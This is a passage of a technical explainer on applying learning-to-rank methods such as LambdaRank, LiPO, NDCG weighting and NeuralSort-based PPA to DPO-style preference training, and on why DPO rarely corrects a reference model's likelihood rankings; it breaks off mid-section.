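| y₃ over y₄ | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.010 (wrong order) |

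In order P, the weights raise the share of the total pull from the one wrong pair, which is at the top, from 47 per cent under RankNet to 64 per cent under LambdaRank. In order Q, they reduce the share from the three wrong pairs from 84 per cent to 38 per cent, and the strongest pull is on y₁ over y₄, which are already in the right order. This happens because swapping responses in the lower places changes NDCG only a little, while swapping the best response with the worst would reduce it a lot.

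### What LambdaLoss added

LambdaRank did well in practice. A combination of models that used its decision-tree version, LambdaMART, won the main track of a 2010 Yahoo competition. But nobody knew what loss LambdaRank minimised, or whether it had one. Burges describes an experimental check that nudges a trained model's parameters in random directions and measures whether average NDCG falls. If it falls in all of 459 directions, one can be 99 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of directions would raise it. This is evidence of a local maximum, but a better one could exist elsewhere.

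Wang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The LambdaLoss Framework for Ranking Metric Optimization*, supplied the loss function that LambdaRank lacked. They raise each pair's Bradley-Terry probability to the power of that pair's NDCG change. The negative logarithm of the result is the pairwise loss multiplied by the NDCG change, as LambdaRank's gradient implies. Training alternates between sorting the items by their current scores and minimising the weighted loss with that order fixed. This is an expectation-maximisation procedure, a standard method that converges to a local minimum.

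They also prove that the loss is a coarse upper bound on a cost derived from NDCG. At position 4, the discount removes 0.57 of each unit of gain, but the figure in LambdaRank's bound is 0.84. At position 10 the figures are 0.71 and 1.65, so the bound exaggerates errors far down the list. As a result, if the score gaps are large after the move in Burges's example, LambdaRank still pushes the lower relevant page 1.8 times as hard as the upper one. That is better than RankNet's factor of 2.7, but to improve NDCG the upper page should get the stronger push.

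A tighter bound leads to different weights, which depend only on how far apart two items are in the list, not on where they are in it. The difference in gains is multiplied by 0.369 for neighbours, 0.131 for items two places apart and 0.069 for items three places apart. On a large set of web searches from Microsoft, these weights raised NDCG for the top five results from 44.1 to 44.9 (out of 100) in one software library. In a second library, with settings tuned for each method, they scored 50.1, compared with 50.7 for LambdaMART.

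Wang, Li and colleagues attribute the second result to overfitting. With LambdaMART's settings, the new weights reached an NDCG of 98.7 on the training data, compared with 64.2 for LambdaMART. A mixture of the two weights did best on unseen queries, with an NDCG of 51.2. A loss that follows NDCG more closely therefore needs more protection against memorising the training lists. The same risk applies to language models trained on a few thousand prompts.

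### The same weights in DPO

Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, which they presented at the NAACL conference in 2025, treat the prompt as a search query and the responses as documents. The score sᵢ of a response is its implicit reward, as in DPO. Their preferred loss, LiPO-λ, is a sum over all pairs in which yᵢ has a higher label than yⱼ:

L = Σ Δᵢⱼ · log(1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

Δᵢⱼ = |Gᵢ − Gⱼ| · |1/log(1 + τ(i)) − 1/log(1 + τ(j))|

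Here G is the usual gain, and τ(i) is the position of yᵢ when the list is sorted by the current implicit rewards. The weight Δᵢⱼ is the change in DCG from swapping the two responses. LiPO leaves out the division that turns DCG into NDCG. The LiPO-λ loss is the DPO loss summed over all pairs in the list, with each pair weighted by Δᵢⱼ. The weights change whenever training changes the order of the list.

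Label differences, which DPO ignores, can greatly change a pair's weight in LiPO-λ. Suppose one list has labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, another has 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, and both are in the right order. The pair of best and worst responses has about 50 times as much weight in the first list as in the second.

With two responses per prompt, however, a swap always exchanges positions 1 and 2. The discount factor is then the same for every pair, so the weight varies only with the label difference. The most common kind of preference data has two responses per prompt and records only the winner. The label difference is then constant too, and LiPO-λ becomes ordinary DPO with a different scale.

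### How LiPO was tested

The main experiments covered summarising Reddit posts and answering requests from the helpful part of Anthropic's dialogue dataset. The policy was T5-large, an older Google model with 770 million parameters. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it on example answers, then sampled eight responses to each prompt. An 11-billion-parameter reward model compared every pair of responses, and each response's label was its average probability of winning.

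These labels are Borda scores within the list, so they measure strength of preference only as far as the reward model's probabilities do. They lie between 0 and 1, where the gain function is nearly linear. Moving from 0.8 to 1 adds only 1.7 times as much gain as moving from 0 to 0.2, so most of the emphasis on the top of the list must come from the discount.

DPO was trained on all the pairs from the same lists, which makes the comparison fair and DPO stronger than if it had used a single pair. The table gives percentage win rates against the datasets' example answers, according to the reward model and to PaLM 2, a larger language model. The last column gives results from people who saw summaries or replies from DPO, LiPO-λ and a Plackett-Luce version of DPO, and chose the best or expressed no preference.

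| Policy and task | Reward model: DPO / LiPO-λ | PaLM 2: DPO / LiPO-λ | People: DPO / LiPO-λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million, summaries | 88.5 / 90.6 | 67.1 / 68.3 | 19 / 40 |
| 770 million, dialogue | 91.1 / 92.6 | 44.8 / 47.9 | 20 / 27 |
| 11 billion, summaries | 96.2 / 97.3 | 82.4 / 83.8 | 25 / 27 |
| 11 billion, dialogue | 97.5 / 98.3 | 68.8 / 69.8 | not tested |

LiPO-λ leads in every row, but the size of the lead is uncertain. The reward model's scores are the weakest evidence, since the same model produced the training labels and selected the checkpoint. PaLM 2, which had no part in training, gave LiPO-λ a lead of 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap in three of its four comparisons. People strongly preferred the small model's summaries when it was trained with LiPO-λ, but the difference was only two points with the larger model.

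In a third dataset, OpenAssistant, people ranked three responses per prompt but did not grade them. LiPO-λ won 27.1 per cent of comparisons on this dataset, and DPO won 25.5 per cent. The test set has only 155 prompts, so the difference amounts to two or three prompts.

With the small model, the Plackett-Luce loss, which fits the order of the whole list, did no better than pairwise DPO on any of the three datasets, apart from a negligible 0.04-point lead on summaries when PaLM 2 was the judge. Access to lists is therefore not enough to explain LiPO-λ's results. To test which part of the weight matters, Liu and colleagues replaced the gain difference with a constant, then the discount difference, then both. The full weight did best on both tasks. Longer lists helped most methods, but only LiPO-λ improved steadily as the lists grew.

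A policy trained with a squared-error loss, which fits each implicit reward to its label, won only 40 per cent of summary comparisons judged by PaLM 2. This is worse than one might expect from Usunier and Calauzènes' theory, in which regression is enough to rank well by NDCG. One likely reason is that the labels are all positive. To fit them exactly, the policy would have to give every response in the list, including the worst, a higher probability than the reference model does.

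Liu and colleagues report win rates but neither NDCG nor ranking accuracy. Their results support using the weights to get somewhat better responses, but don't show whether the trained policy ranks responses better.

### Margins that keep growing

The weights change how much each pair contributes to the total loss, but each pair still has a logistic loss on the difference in implicit reward, which approaches zero only as that difference goes to infinity. Two responses never share a position, so a pair with different labels always has a positive weight, even when the responses are already ranked perfectly.

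In the list of four, the six NDCG weights add up to 0.69 in order P and 1.00 in the right order. The total rises because the best response is now first, so swapping it with a lower response would reduce NDCG more. With scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the total pull in the right order is still two-thirds of its value in order P. Doubling the scores leaves NDCG at 1 but cuts the weighted loss from 0.130 to 0.032, so training keeps widening the gaps between scores.

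The weighted loss can also be lower for a wrong order than for the right one. In the earlier list of three, the total loss with NDCG weights is still much lower for the model that swaps the two best responses (0.156) than for the model with the right order (0.401). This doesn't contradict the proof of Wang, Li and colleagues, because the training loss omits the terms in their bound that depend on the current order.

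LiPO-λ still ranks responses by implicit reward, which determines both the margins and the positions. As with DPO, the preferred response can therefore rank first while the policy is still more likely to produce the other one. At the start of training, every implicit reward is zero, so the first set of weights depends on how the software breaks ties.

### Later variants

Some newer methods use the name lambda differently. *LamPO* (2026), which trains reasoning models on groups of their own answers, weights each pair by the difference in reward and by the policy's relative confidence in the two answers. It applies no discount for position. In *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025), lambda sets the balance between criteria such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

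*Language Chain in Alignment* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does use NDCG weights on implicit rewards. Its method, CRPO, adapts models to languages other than English. Each prompt has a good and a bad response in the target language, plus English versions of both. The labels rank them in a fixed order: good in the target language, good in English, bad in the target language, bad in English. The main version uses the distance-based weights from LambdaLoss and adds a term that directly raises the likelihood of the best response.

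In tests on three models of seven or eight billion parameters in Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Bengali, CRPO had a higher win rate than DPO in all 15 combinations of model and language, by 2 to 24 percentage points. The largest gains were in Swahili and Bengali, where DPO often made the model worse than it was before preference training. Each model was trained on 3,000 translated preference pairs per language, and GPT-5 judged its answers to 805 questions against those of the same model before preference training, with a correction for length.

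DPO compared responses only within each language, so these gains could come from the extra comparisons between languages. In a more informative test, giving all of CRPO's pairs equal weight noticeably reduced performance, and all three NDCG-based weightings that Lee and colleagues tried did better. They explain that without the weights, the model drifted towards answering in English. This is good evidence for weighting when a list combines two goals of unequal importance. It is weaker evidence for weighting by position, because equal weights remove the label differences along with the discounts. LiPO's tests are still the ones that separate the two.

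On held-out pairs, CRPO produced larger margins than DPO. It also raised the likelihood of the preferred responses, which DPO left roughly unchanged. CRPO's separate likelihood term could explain that increase even without the ranking weights.

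## DPO on Anthropic's preference data: rewards improve, rankings rarely flip

Ranking accuracy, which Liu and colleagues did not measure in their LiPO tests, is the main subject of Chen and colleagues' work. They measured it on released models, calculated how high it could go if training worked perfectly, and tracked it during their own DPO runs. Their work covers only pairwise methods, but it shows what happens to the model's likelihood ranking of responses as the Bradley-Terry loss falls.

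### Released models

Chen and colleagues sampled 1,000 examples from each of six preference datasets and computed each response's likelihood under 14 open models. They include GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and four models that developers had already tuned on preferences: Zephyr-7B-DPO, Tulu-2-DPO-7B, Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT. For five of the datasets, the table gives the lowest and highest ranking accuracy among the 14 models, in per cent.

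| Dataset | Raw likelihood | Divided by length |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF, test pairs | 45.5–46.7 | 49.5–52.9 |
| Stanford Human Preferences (Reddit votes), test pairs | 23.1–24.8 | 40.6–45.3 |
| Alpaca Farm, pairs with several human raters | 39.1–42.1 | 49.8–55.6 |
| Synthetic Instruct, machine-written pairs | 65.9–79.6 | 56.6–95.1 |
| UltraFeedback, lists of four | 1.2–1.8 | 2.1–3.5 |

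Most of the raw figures for pairs are below 50 per cent, probably because the preferred response is usually longer. Model quality seems to matter little, since GPT-2 scores 46.0 per cent on the HH-RLHF test pairs and Llama 2 7B scores 46.3. Dividing by response length raises the HH-RLHF and Alpaca Farm figures to roughly chance. On UltraFeedback, where a model must get the whole order right, every model scores below the 4.2 per cent expected from random orders.

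Synthetic Instruct is the exception. GPT-2, which has had no preference training, ranks 81.5 per cent of its pairs correctly after the length adjustment, so most of these pairs must be easy to tell apart.

Two of the preference-tuned models can be compared with the models their DPO training started from. On the HH-RLHF test pairs, Zephyr's raw accuracy was 46.2 per cent before DPO and 46.5 after, while Tulu 2 went from 46.7 to 46.1. On Alpaca Farm, Zephyr went from 41.5 to 42.1 per cent and Tulu 2 from 41.9 to 42.1. DPO hardly changed how either model ranks responses written by others, and differences this small could be noise at these sample sizes.

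Chen and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses with several models and found no significant increase in ranking accuracy. This does not surprise them, since a model that sees only the good responses learns nothing about how they compare with the bad ones.

### The best accuracy that training could reach

A low accuracy is not necessarily a failure of training, because even the optimal policy can keep some of its reference model's errors. If α is the share of raters who prefer y_w, the optimal gap is δ_ref + log[α/(1 − α)]/β, so the optimal policy ranks a pair correctly when

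[π_ref(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] · [α/(1 − α)]^(1/β) > 1

Chen and colleagues call the share of pairs that meet this condition the idealised ranking accuracy. A unanimous vote would shift the gap by an infinite amount, so they treat it as 99.9 per cent agreement, which shifts the gap by 69 nats when β = 0.1.

The calculation needs individual votes, which Alpaca Farm provides. It also needs β, which developers do not always publish, so Chen and colleagues tried five values between 0.01 and 10. The table gives, in per cent, each model's actual accuracy and its median idealised accuracy across those values, with the range in brackets.

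| Model | Actual, raw | Idealised, raw | Actual, divided by length | Idealised, divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42 | 99 (90–100) | 54 | 98 (86–100) |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42 | 99 (91–100) | 53 | 97 (87–100) |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40 | 99 (91–100) | 53 | 97 (87–100) |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40 | 93 (67–100) | 54 | 73 (73–97) |

The alignment gap, Chen and colleagues' term for the difference between the actual accuracy and the median ideal accuracy, ranges from 19 to 59 percentage points.

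These ideals are probably too high. Agreement among four raters is weak evidence that 99.9 per cent of people would agree. If the true share were 95 per cent, perfect training at β = 0.1 would move the gap by 29 nats, not 69. The length-normalised version also adds the full shift to a per-token gap, although the formula applies to whole responses.

The raw ideals are hard to reconcile with the formula. At β = 10, even a unanimous vote moves the gap by only 0.69 nats. Zephyr's starting model ranks 41.5 per cent of these pairs correctly, so an ideal of 90 per cent would require almost half of all pairs to have a gap between −0.69 and 0, which is implausible for responses dozens of tokens long.

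The ideal also assumes training on the tested pairs, which these models probably never saw. The alignment gap could come from poor optimisation, different training data or an inflated ideal, and the survey cannot distinguish between them. Finding out what DPO does to the pairs it trains on requires tracking those pairs during training.

### What happened during training

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF and then applied DPO, with three random seeds for each model. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia for five epochs, and Llama 2 for one to limit compute. They used validation data to choose β from 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 for GPT-2 and Pythia, and set it to 0.1 for Llama 2.

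They then took 1,000 of the training pairs and sorted them into four groups by whether the reference model ranked the pair correctly and whether the current policy did. The loss fell steadily and the margin between implicit rewards grew in every group except the one where the reference model was right and the policy was wrong. But the ranking of most pairs did not change. In the Pythia run that they show in detail, the policy had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the wrongly ranked pairs when it reached its lowest validation loss. They report the same main result for the other models and seeds.

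Before any fine-tuning, Pythia 2.8B ranks 46.6 per cent of the HH-RLHF training pairs correctly by raw likelihood. If DPO starts from about that level and corrects fewer than a tenth of the misranked pairs, accuracy can rise by at most about five points, and by less if DPO also misranks pairs that were right. By this rough estimate, final accuracy would be near 50 per cent, close to what the SimPO paper reports for DPO.

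Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the validation loss had begun to rise. DPO can therefore correct these rankings on its training pairs if it runs long enough to overfit. Developers normally stop training well before that, and most of the GPT-2 and Pythia runs reached their lowest validation loss at the end of the first pass through the data.

### How far the loss must fall

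The reason lies in the reference model's term in the DPO loss. Suppose the reference model favours the worse response by c nats, so that c = log π_ref(y_l | x) − log π_ref(y_w | x). This is −δ_ref, and the loss for the pair becomes

L = −log σ(β(δ + c))

where δ is the policy's own likelihood gap. The policy ranks the pair correctly when δ is at least 0, which means that β(δ + c) is at least βc. Since −log σ falls as its argument rises, this is equivalent to

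L ≤ −log σ(βc)

This is Theorem 4.1 of Chen et al. The implicit reward ranks the pair correctly under a much weaker condition, δ + c > 0, which holds whenever the loss is below log 2 (about 0.693), regardless of c.

For a pair with β = 0.1 and c = 20, if training shifts the gap by 10 nats, the margin is 1 and the loss is 0.31, less than half its starting value. The implicit reward now favours the better response. But the likelihood gap has only moved from −20 to −10, so the worse response is still about 22,000 times as probable as the better one. The likelihood ranking becomes correct only when the loss falls below 0.127.

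The table gives the same threshold for other values of c, again with β = 0.1. Since σ(margin) is the predicted probability that a rater prefers y_w, each loss corresponds to a predicted preference. The last column gives the pair's gradient weight when the ranking flips, as a share of its initial weight.

| Reference model's error, c | Loss needed | Predicted preference for y_w | Gradient weight left |
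|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nats | 0.474 | 62% | 76% |
| 10 nats | 0.313 | 73% | 54% |
| 20 nats | 0.127 | 88% | 24% |
| 50 nats | 0.0067 | 99.3% | 1.3% |
| 100 nats | 0.000045 | 99.995% | 0.009% |

If the reference model favours the worse response by 50 or 100 nats, the trained model must assign the human preference a probability close to 1 before it ranks the pair correctly. A well-calibrated model should never assign a probability that high if the data contain some disagreement. When the reference model already favours the better response by 20 nats, the ranking stays correct at any loss up to 2.13, far above the loss at the start of training.

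The theorem is exact, but it only restates the loss. It shows how far a pair has to move for its ranking to be corrected, not whether training will move it that far. Chen and colleagues conclude that even mild errors in the reference model can make it virtually impossible for DPO to correct a ranking. That holds for errors of many tens of nats, which long responses easily produce. For an error of 5 nats, the loss has to fall to 0.474, which is not an unusual target. Their plot of individual pairs at the best checkpoint fits this reading, since the policy mostly ranks correctly the pairs that the reference model already ranked correctly.

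The analysis extends to Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO that uses a squared error. IPO trains the gap towards a fixed target, δ_ref + 1/(2τ), where δ_ref is the starting gap and τ plays a similar role to β. With τ = 0.1, the target is 5 nats above the starting gap. A pair that begins at −20 should therefore end at −15, where its IPO loss is exactly zero but its ranking is still wrong. DPO has no fixed target, and its loss on a pair with a single recorded winner always falls as the margin widens.

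### Equal weights at the start

Every reward margin is zero before the first step, so every pair starts with the same loss and the same gradient weight, β/2. A pair that the reference model misranks by 100 nats gets the same weight as one it ranks correctly by 100 nats.

Later, each pair's weight depends only on how far its gap has moved. Two pairs whose gaps have both risen by 10 nats keep 54 per cent of their initial weight, even if one gap is now −90 and the other is +110.

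Even with equal weights, some pairs will move much further than others. The weight multiplies the difference between two log-likelihood gradients, which varies with the length and content of the responses, and all pairs share the same parameters. The weighting does not direct the larger movements to the pairs with the wrong order.

*AMaPO* describes this as overfitting and underfitting at the same time. It writes the DPO loss as −log σ(βδ − βδ_ref), so the reference model's gap acts as a target for the policy's gap. If the reference model misranks a pair, the target is negative, and the policy can meet it while still ranking the pair wrongly. If the reference model ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin, the target is high, and training keeps widening the gap even though the order is already right. In DPO, the σ term in the gradient starts at 0.5 for every pair. If the loss contained only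 βδ, that term would start at 0.88 for a gap of −20 and 0.12 for a gap of +20.

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the term "premature satisfaction" for the first half of this problem, where the gradient fades before the policy has reached the right order. Yang and colleagues argue that a policy can become trapped, with the loss still falling and the order still wrong, but "trapped" is too strong for moderate errors. A pair that starts 20 nats wrong still has 24 per cent of its initial gradient weight when it reaches the boundary between the wrong and right order, so continued training would push it across. The word is more accurate for a pair that starts 50 nats wrong, which has only 1.3 per cent of its initial weight left at the boundary.

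β controls how quickly a pair's weight falls. After a shift of 10 nats, a pair keeps 95 per cent of its initial weight if β = 0.01, but less than 0.01 per cent if β = 1. A smaller β therefore makes large corrections easier, but it also lets the policy drift further from the reference model on every pair, including those that need no correction.

Chen and colleagues suggest stronger reference models, or variants of DPO that refresh the reference model and the data during training. Refreshing the reference model resets every margin to zero and every weight to β/2. In the example with c = 20, a first round that moves the gap by 10 nats would leave c = 10, and a second round that moves it another 10 nats would bring the two responses level. The weight would fall to 54 per cent of its starting value in each round, compared with 24 per cent in a single run covering the same 20 nats.

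### A lower loss with every ranking wrong

Given these facts, the method with the better Bradley-Terry loss can have the worse ranking accuracy. For example, ten pairs might all start in the wrong order, each by 20 nats, with β set to 0.1. Method A moves every gap by 10 nats in the right direction. Method B moves six gaps by 30 nats in the right direction and the other four by 1 nat in the wrong direction.

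| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Final likelihood gaps | −10 on all ten | +10 on six, −21 on four |
| Margins | 1 on all ten | 3 on six, −0.1 on four |
| Mean DPO loss | 0.313 | 0.327 |
| Reward accuracy | 100% | 60% |
| Ranking accuracy | 0% | 60% |

Method B's six pairs with large margins have a loss of 0.049 each, but its four pairs with negative margins have a loss of 0.744 each, which raises its mean loss above method A's. A developer who watched the loss and the reward accuracy would choose method A, even though that model still gives the worse response the higher likelihood in all ten pairs.

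Because the logistic loss is convex, it is lower when progress is spread evenly across pairs. Suppose training can move the ten gaps by 100 nats in total. Giving each pair 10 nats produces a mean loss of 0.313, the lowest possible for that total, and corrects no rankings. Giving five pairs 20 nats each and the others none produces a higher mean loss of 0.410, but it brings those five level, which counts as correct under Chen and colleagues' definition. Real training has no fixed budget of nats, but the loss still favours even progress, while ranking accuracy improves only when a pair's negative gap reaches zero or above.

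Whether choosing by NDCG would give a different result depends on the score used to sort the responses. If the preferred response in each pair is labelled 1 and the other 0, a pair in the wrong order has an NDCG of 0.631.

| Score that sorts each pair | Mean NDCG, method A | Mean NDCG, method B |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward | 1 | 0.852 |
| Policy likelihood | 0.631 | 0.852 |

Method A is better than method B on DPO's Bradley-Terry loss, and also on NDCG when responses are ranked by implicit reward. Method B has the higher NDCG only when responses are ranked by the policy's likelihood. Replacing the Bradley-Terry loss with NDCG would therefore not be enough to change which method scores better here.

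### Pairs with very different lengths

Length makes a wrong ranking harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues list some of the HH-RLHF pairs with the largest reference errors under Pythia. In the most extreme pair, a user says they will check a review site for a VPN service. The preferred reply is about 150 words of further advice, and the rejected reply is "You're welcome." The reference model favours the short reply by 458 nats. Under Theorem 4.1 with β = 0.1, the loss would have to fall to about 10⁻²⁰ before the long reply ranked first.

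It is unclear whether a good model should rank this pair correctly. A helpful model could answer with any of a vast number of paragraphs, so no single one can have a high probability, while the short reply has few close alternatives. To rank the pair correctly, the model would have to memorise the paragraph or make "You're welcome" almost impossible, and it can give useful advice most of the time without doing either.

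DPO also failed on the implicit reward for pairs of this kind. The three hard pairs in the list had losses of 3.05, 2.2 and 0.95, averaged over three seeds. All three averages are above log 2, the loss when the gap is unchanged, so training moved the gap in the wrong direction in at least one seed for each pair.

Three other pairs had reference errors of less than half a nat, so almost any movement in the right direction should be enough to correct the ranking. Two of them ended with losses of 0.19 and 0.16, well below the threshold of about 0.68 for β = 0.1. The third, a conversation about putting a piano out of tune, ended at 0.86. The pairs that the reference model already ranked correctly by a wide margin are less reliable examples. One has a reported gap of 676 nats, but its dispreferred reply is a six-word question, which would mean more than 70 nats per token. The printed text or the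 figure may be incomplete.

Dividing by length removes some of these effects, but accuracy on HH-RLHF is low with or without it, so length alone cannot explain the low accuracy. Inconsistent labels may explain part of the rest, since even a perfect ranker would disagree with some of a single rater's labels. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy rises with win rate only while the policy stays near the reference model, so higher accuracy would not always mean better answers.

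Chen and colleagues acknowledge that all nine training runs used one dataset. The theorem applies to any dataset, but the share of rankings that DPO corrects depends on how large the reference model's errors are. A dataset with shorter responses, or with pairs of similar length, could produce many more corrections. Their analysis also covers only the preference pairs used in training, so it does not predict how a model will rank new responses.

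### Later measurements

The models in the survey date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a repeat on models released in 2025 or 2026. The closest later measurement is in *AMaPO*, which reports DPO's ranking accuracy on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For the "base" versions, the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model themselves before DPO. For the "instruct" versions, they started from the developers' chat model and trained it on pairs of its own responses that a reward model had selected.

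The table shows DPO's accuracy, in per cent, on UltraFeedback data and on RM-Bench, a test for reward models. The preferred response has the better style in RM-Bench's easy pairs and the worse style in its hard pairs.

| Starting model | UltraFeedback, familiar prompts and sources | UltraFeedback, new prompts and sources | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, same style | RM-Bench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
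| Mistral 7B, base | 69.7 | 67.4 | 89.8 | 58.7 | 18.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 64.7 | 60.3 | 91.6 | 57.4 | 15.0 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 82.2 | 72.9 | 91.3 | 55.5 | 12.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 79.2 | 66.2 | 89.6 | 55.4 | 15.1 |

The UltraFeedback figures are much higher than the near-chance results on HH-RLHF, but without the starting models' accuracy, we can't tell whether DPO corrected more rankings. *AMaPO* also measures ranking accuracy by the policy's likelihood without specifying whether that likelihood is divided by length, a choice that changed some results in the earlier survey by 20 points.

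The models average between 53 and 56 per cent on RM-Bench, much like those in the earlier survey. They rank about nine in ten pairs correctly when style favours the right response, but fewer than one in five when it favours the wrong one. If the errors were random, both figures would be near 50 per cent. The models seem to rank mainly by style, and DPO either left this unchanged or strengthened it.

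Theoretical work has begun to treat the implicit reward's order as itself a target. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) defines DPO's preference accuracy as how often the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's is higher under the policy than under the reference model. This is reward accuracy with half credit for ties. The paper also notes that both responses can lose probability while the ratio shifts toward the preferred one, so a correct implicit reward order does not imply that the preferred response became more likely.

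*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) keeps the DPO loss and adds a penalty on the response that the reference model would produce by always choosing the most probable next token. The penalty applies only while the policy gives the dispreferred response a higher likelihood than the preferred one. In the ten-pair example, it would apply to all ten of method A's pairs, even though the implicit rewards rank every pair correctly.

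## Permutative Preference Alignment: training on a smooth version of NDCG

LiPO-λ and CRPO keep the Bradley-Terry loss for each pair and use NDCG only to set the weights. Permutative Preference Alignment (PPA) drops the pairwise loss and trains on a smooth approximation of NDCG. Zhao and colleagues presented it at EMNLP in November 2025. The same method had appeared a year earlier as *Ordinal Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2024). PPA scores responses by their implicit reward, as DPO does, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the objective.

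### From scores to a soft order

A reward model first labels the responses. For each prompt, PPA then works as follows.

1. The policy and the reference model together give each response its implicit reward, s.
2. A procedure called NeuralSort turns these scores into a soft permutation matrix. Row i holds the weight of each response at position i, and each row sums to one.
3. Sinkhorn scaling rescales the rows and columns in turn until the columns sum to one as well.
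4. Multiplying the matrix by the gains gives a blended gain for each position.
5. Each blended gain is multiplied by its position's discount, and the sum is divided by the best possible DCG. The loss is the negative of the result.

Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski designed this loss for web search (*NeuralNDCG*, 2021). It is still used for recommendations, for instance in a fantasy-sports app (Padalkar, *Driving Engagement in Daily Fantasy Sports*, 2026).

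NeuralSort comes from Grover, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Stochastic Optimization of Sorting Networks via Continuous Relaxations*. One can write an exact sort as a matrix of zeros and ones, with a single 1 in each row to mark the response in that position. NeuralSort replaces each such row with a softmax, which turns any set of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. For n responses and a temperature T, the weight of response j at position i is

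softmaxⱼ { [(n + 1 − 2i) · sⱼ − Σₖ |sⱼ − sₖ|] / T }

The factor n + 1 − 2i decreases from positive in the first row to negative in the last, so the rows shift from favouring high scores to favouring low ones. The second term lowers the weight of responses whose scores are far from the others. In the middle row of an odd-length list, n + 1 − 2i is zero, so the second term alone sets the weights and the median gets the largest. Grover and colleagues prove that the largest weight in each row falls on the correct response at any temperature T, and that the matrix approaches the exact sort as T falls to zero.

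Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with the scores 9, 1, 5 and 2. Each cell below gives the weight before Sinkhorn scaling, first at T = 1 and then at T = 10.

| Position | Score 9 | Score 5 | Score 2 | Score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.982 / 0.474 | 0.018 / 0.318 | 0.000 / 0.129 | 0.000 / 0.078 |
| 2 | 0.017 / 0.226 | 0.934 / 0.338 | 0.047 / 0.250 | 0.002 / 0.185 |
| 3 | 0.000 / 0.078 | 0.035 / 0.258 | 0.705 / 0.349 | 0.259 / 0.315 |
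| 4 | 0.000 / 0.021 | 0.000 / 0.158 | 0.269 / 0.390 | 0.731 / 0.431 |
| Column total | 0.999 / 0.800 | 0.987 / 1.072 | 1.021 / 1.118 | 0.993 / 1.010 |

At T = 1, the matrix sorts the scores almost exactly, but the scores of 2 and 1 partly share the last two places. Multiplying the matrix by the scores gives 8.93, 4.92, 1.85 and 1.27 instead of 9, 5, 2 and 1. At T = 10, the result is 6.20, 4.41, 3.00 and 2.19. The total drops from 17 to 15.8 because the highest score has a total weight of only 0.80. Sinkhorn scaling restores the total and gives 6.69, 4.85, 3.21 and 2.26.

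In the same example, the responses with scores 9, 1, 5 and 2 have labels 5, 4, 3 and 2, so the second-best response is ranked last. The true NDCG is 0.958. The smooth version gives 0.959 at T = 1 and 0.874 at T = 10.

### Why the columns must sum to one

Without Sinkhorn scaling, soft sorting can give some gains a total weight above one and others a total weight below one. Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski show a list of six labels whose sum falls from 14 to 13.8 after soft sorting at T = 1. (They print a total of 10.4, which leaves out the first value.) A model can therefore improve its loss by moving a good response to a score where it is overcounted, even if the response's position gets worse.

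A list of three responses shows this. One has a gain of 1, the other two have a gain of 0, and the scores are 0.5, 0 and −0.5. At T = 1, the unscaled loss gives an NDCG of 0.786 when the good response has the top score and 0.807 when it has the middle one, so the wrong order gets the higher NDCG. With scaling, the values are 0.847 and 0.703, so the right order gets the higher NDCG.

*SoftSort* (2020), which proposes a simpler soft sort, describes column sums of one as "not central to soft sorting". That is reasonable for recovering an order, which requires only the largest weight in each row. PPA adds up gains across rows, so it also needs each column to sum to one. In PPA's tests, removing the scaling hurt performance more than any other change, and the win rate on Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, fell from 64.3 to 57.3 per cent.

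Scaling also simplifies the formula. The distance term multiplies every entry in a column by the same factor, so it cancels if the scaling runs until it converges, leaving only (n + 1 − 2i) · sⱼ/T to affect the result.

### With two responses, a close relative of DPO

For a list of two, the soft matrix has a familiar form. The weight of the preferred response at position 1 is σ((s_w − s_l)/T). At T = 1, the setting that Zhao and colleagues use, this is σ(margin), the Bradley-Terry probability. If N is the NDCG of the wrong order, PPA maximises

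N + (1 − N) · σ(margin)

DPO maximises log σ(margin). Apart from the factor 1 − N, which depends on the labels, PPA uses the same probability, σ(margin), without the logarithm.

This changes how much each pair influences training. At a margin of 3, the slope of DPO's loss is 0.047 and the slope of PPA's σ is 0.045. At a margin of −3, DPO's slope is 0.95, but PPA's is still 0.045. DPO therefore puts the most weight on pairs that have moved furthest in the wrong direction, whereas PPA puts the most weight on pairs with margins near zero and very little on the worst ones. PPA's weighting could help if many of the worst pairs have wrong labels, and hurt if they are errors that training should fix.

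Training on longer lists also starts in much the same way under both methods. At the first step, when all scores are tied, PPA pushes each response up or down in proportion to the difference between its gain and the list's average gain. All-pairs DPO pushes each response in proportion to the number of responses it should beat minus the number that should beat it. With labels of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, DPO's pushes are proportional to 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. PPA's, scaled to match DPO's for the top response, are 4, 1.7, −0.3, −2.0 and −3.5. The two methods differ more at the start when the labels are bunched together.

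### ApproxNDCG: smoothing the positions

An older alternative, ApproxNDCG, leaves the gains alone and smooths the positions. A response's position is one plus the number of responses with higher scores. ApproxNDCG replaces each yes-or-no comparison in that count with a sigmoid:

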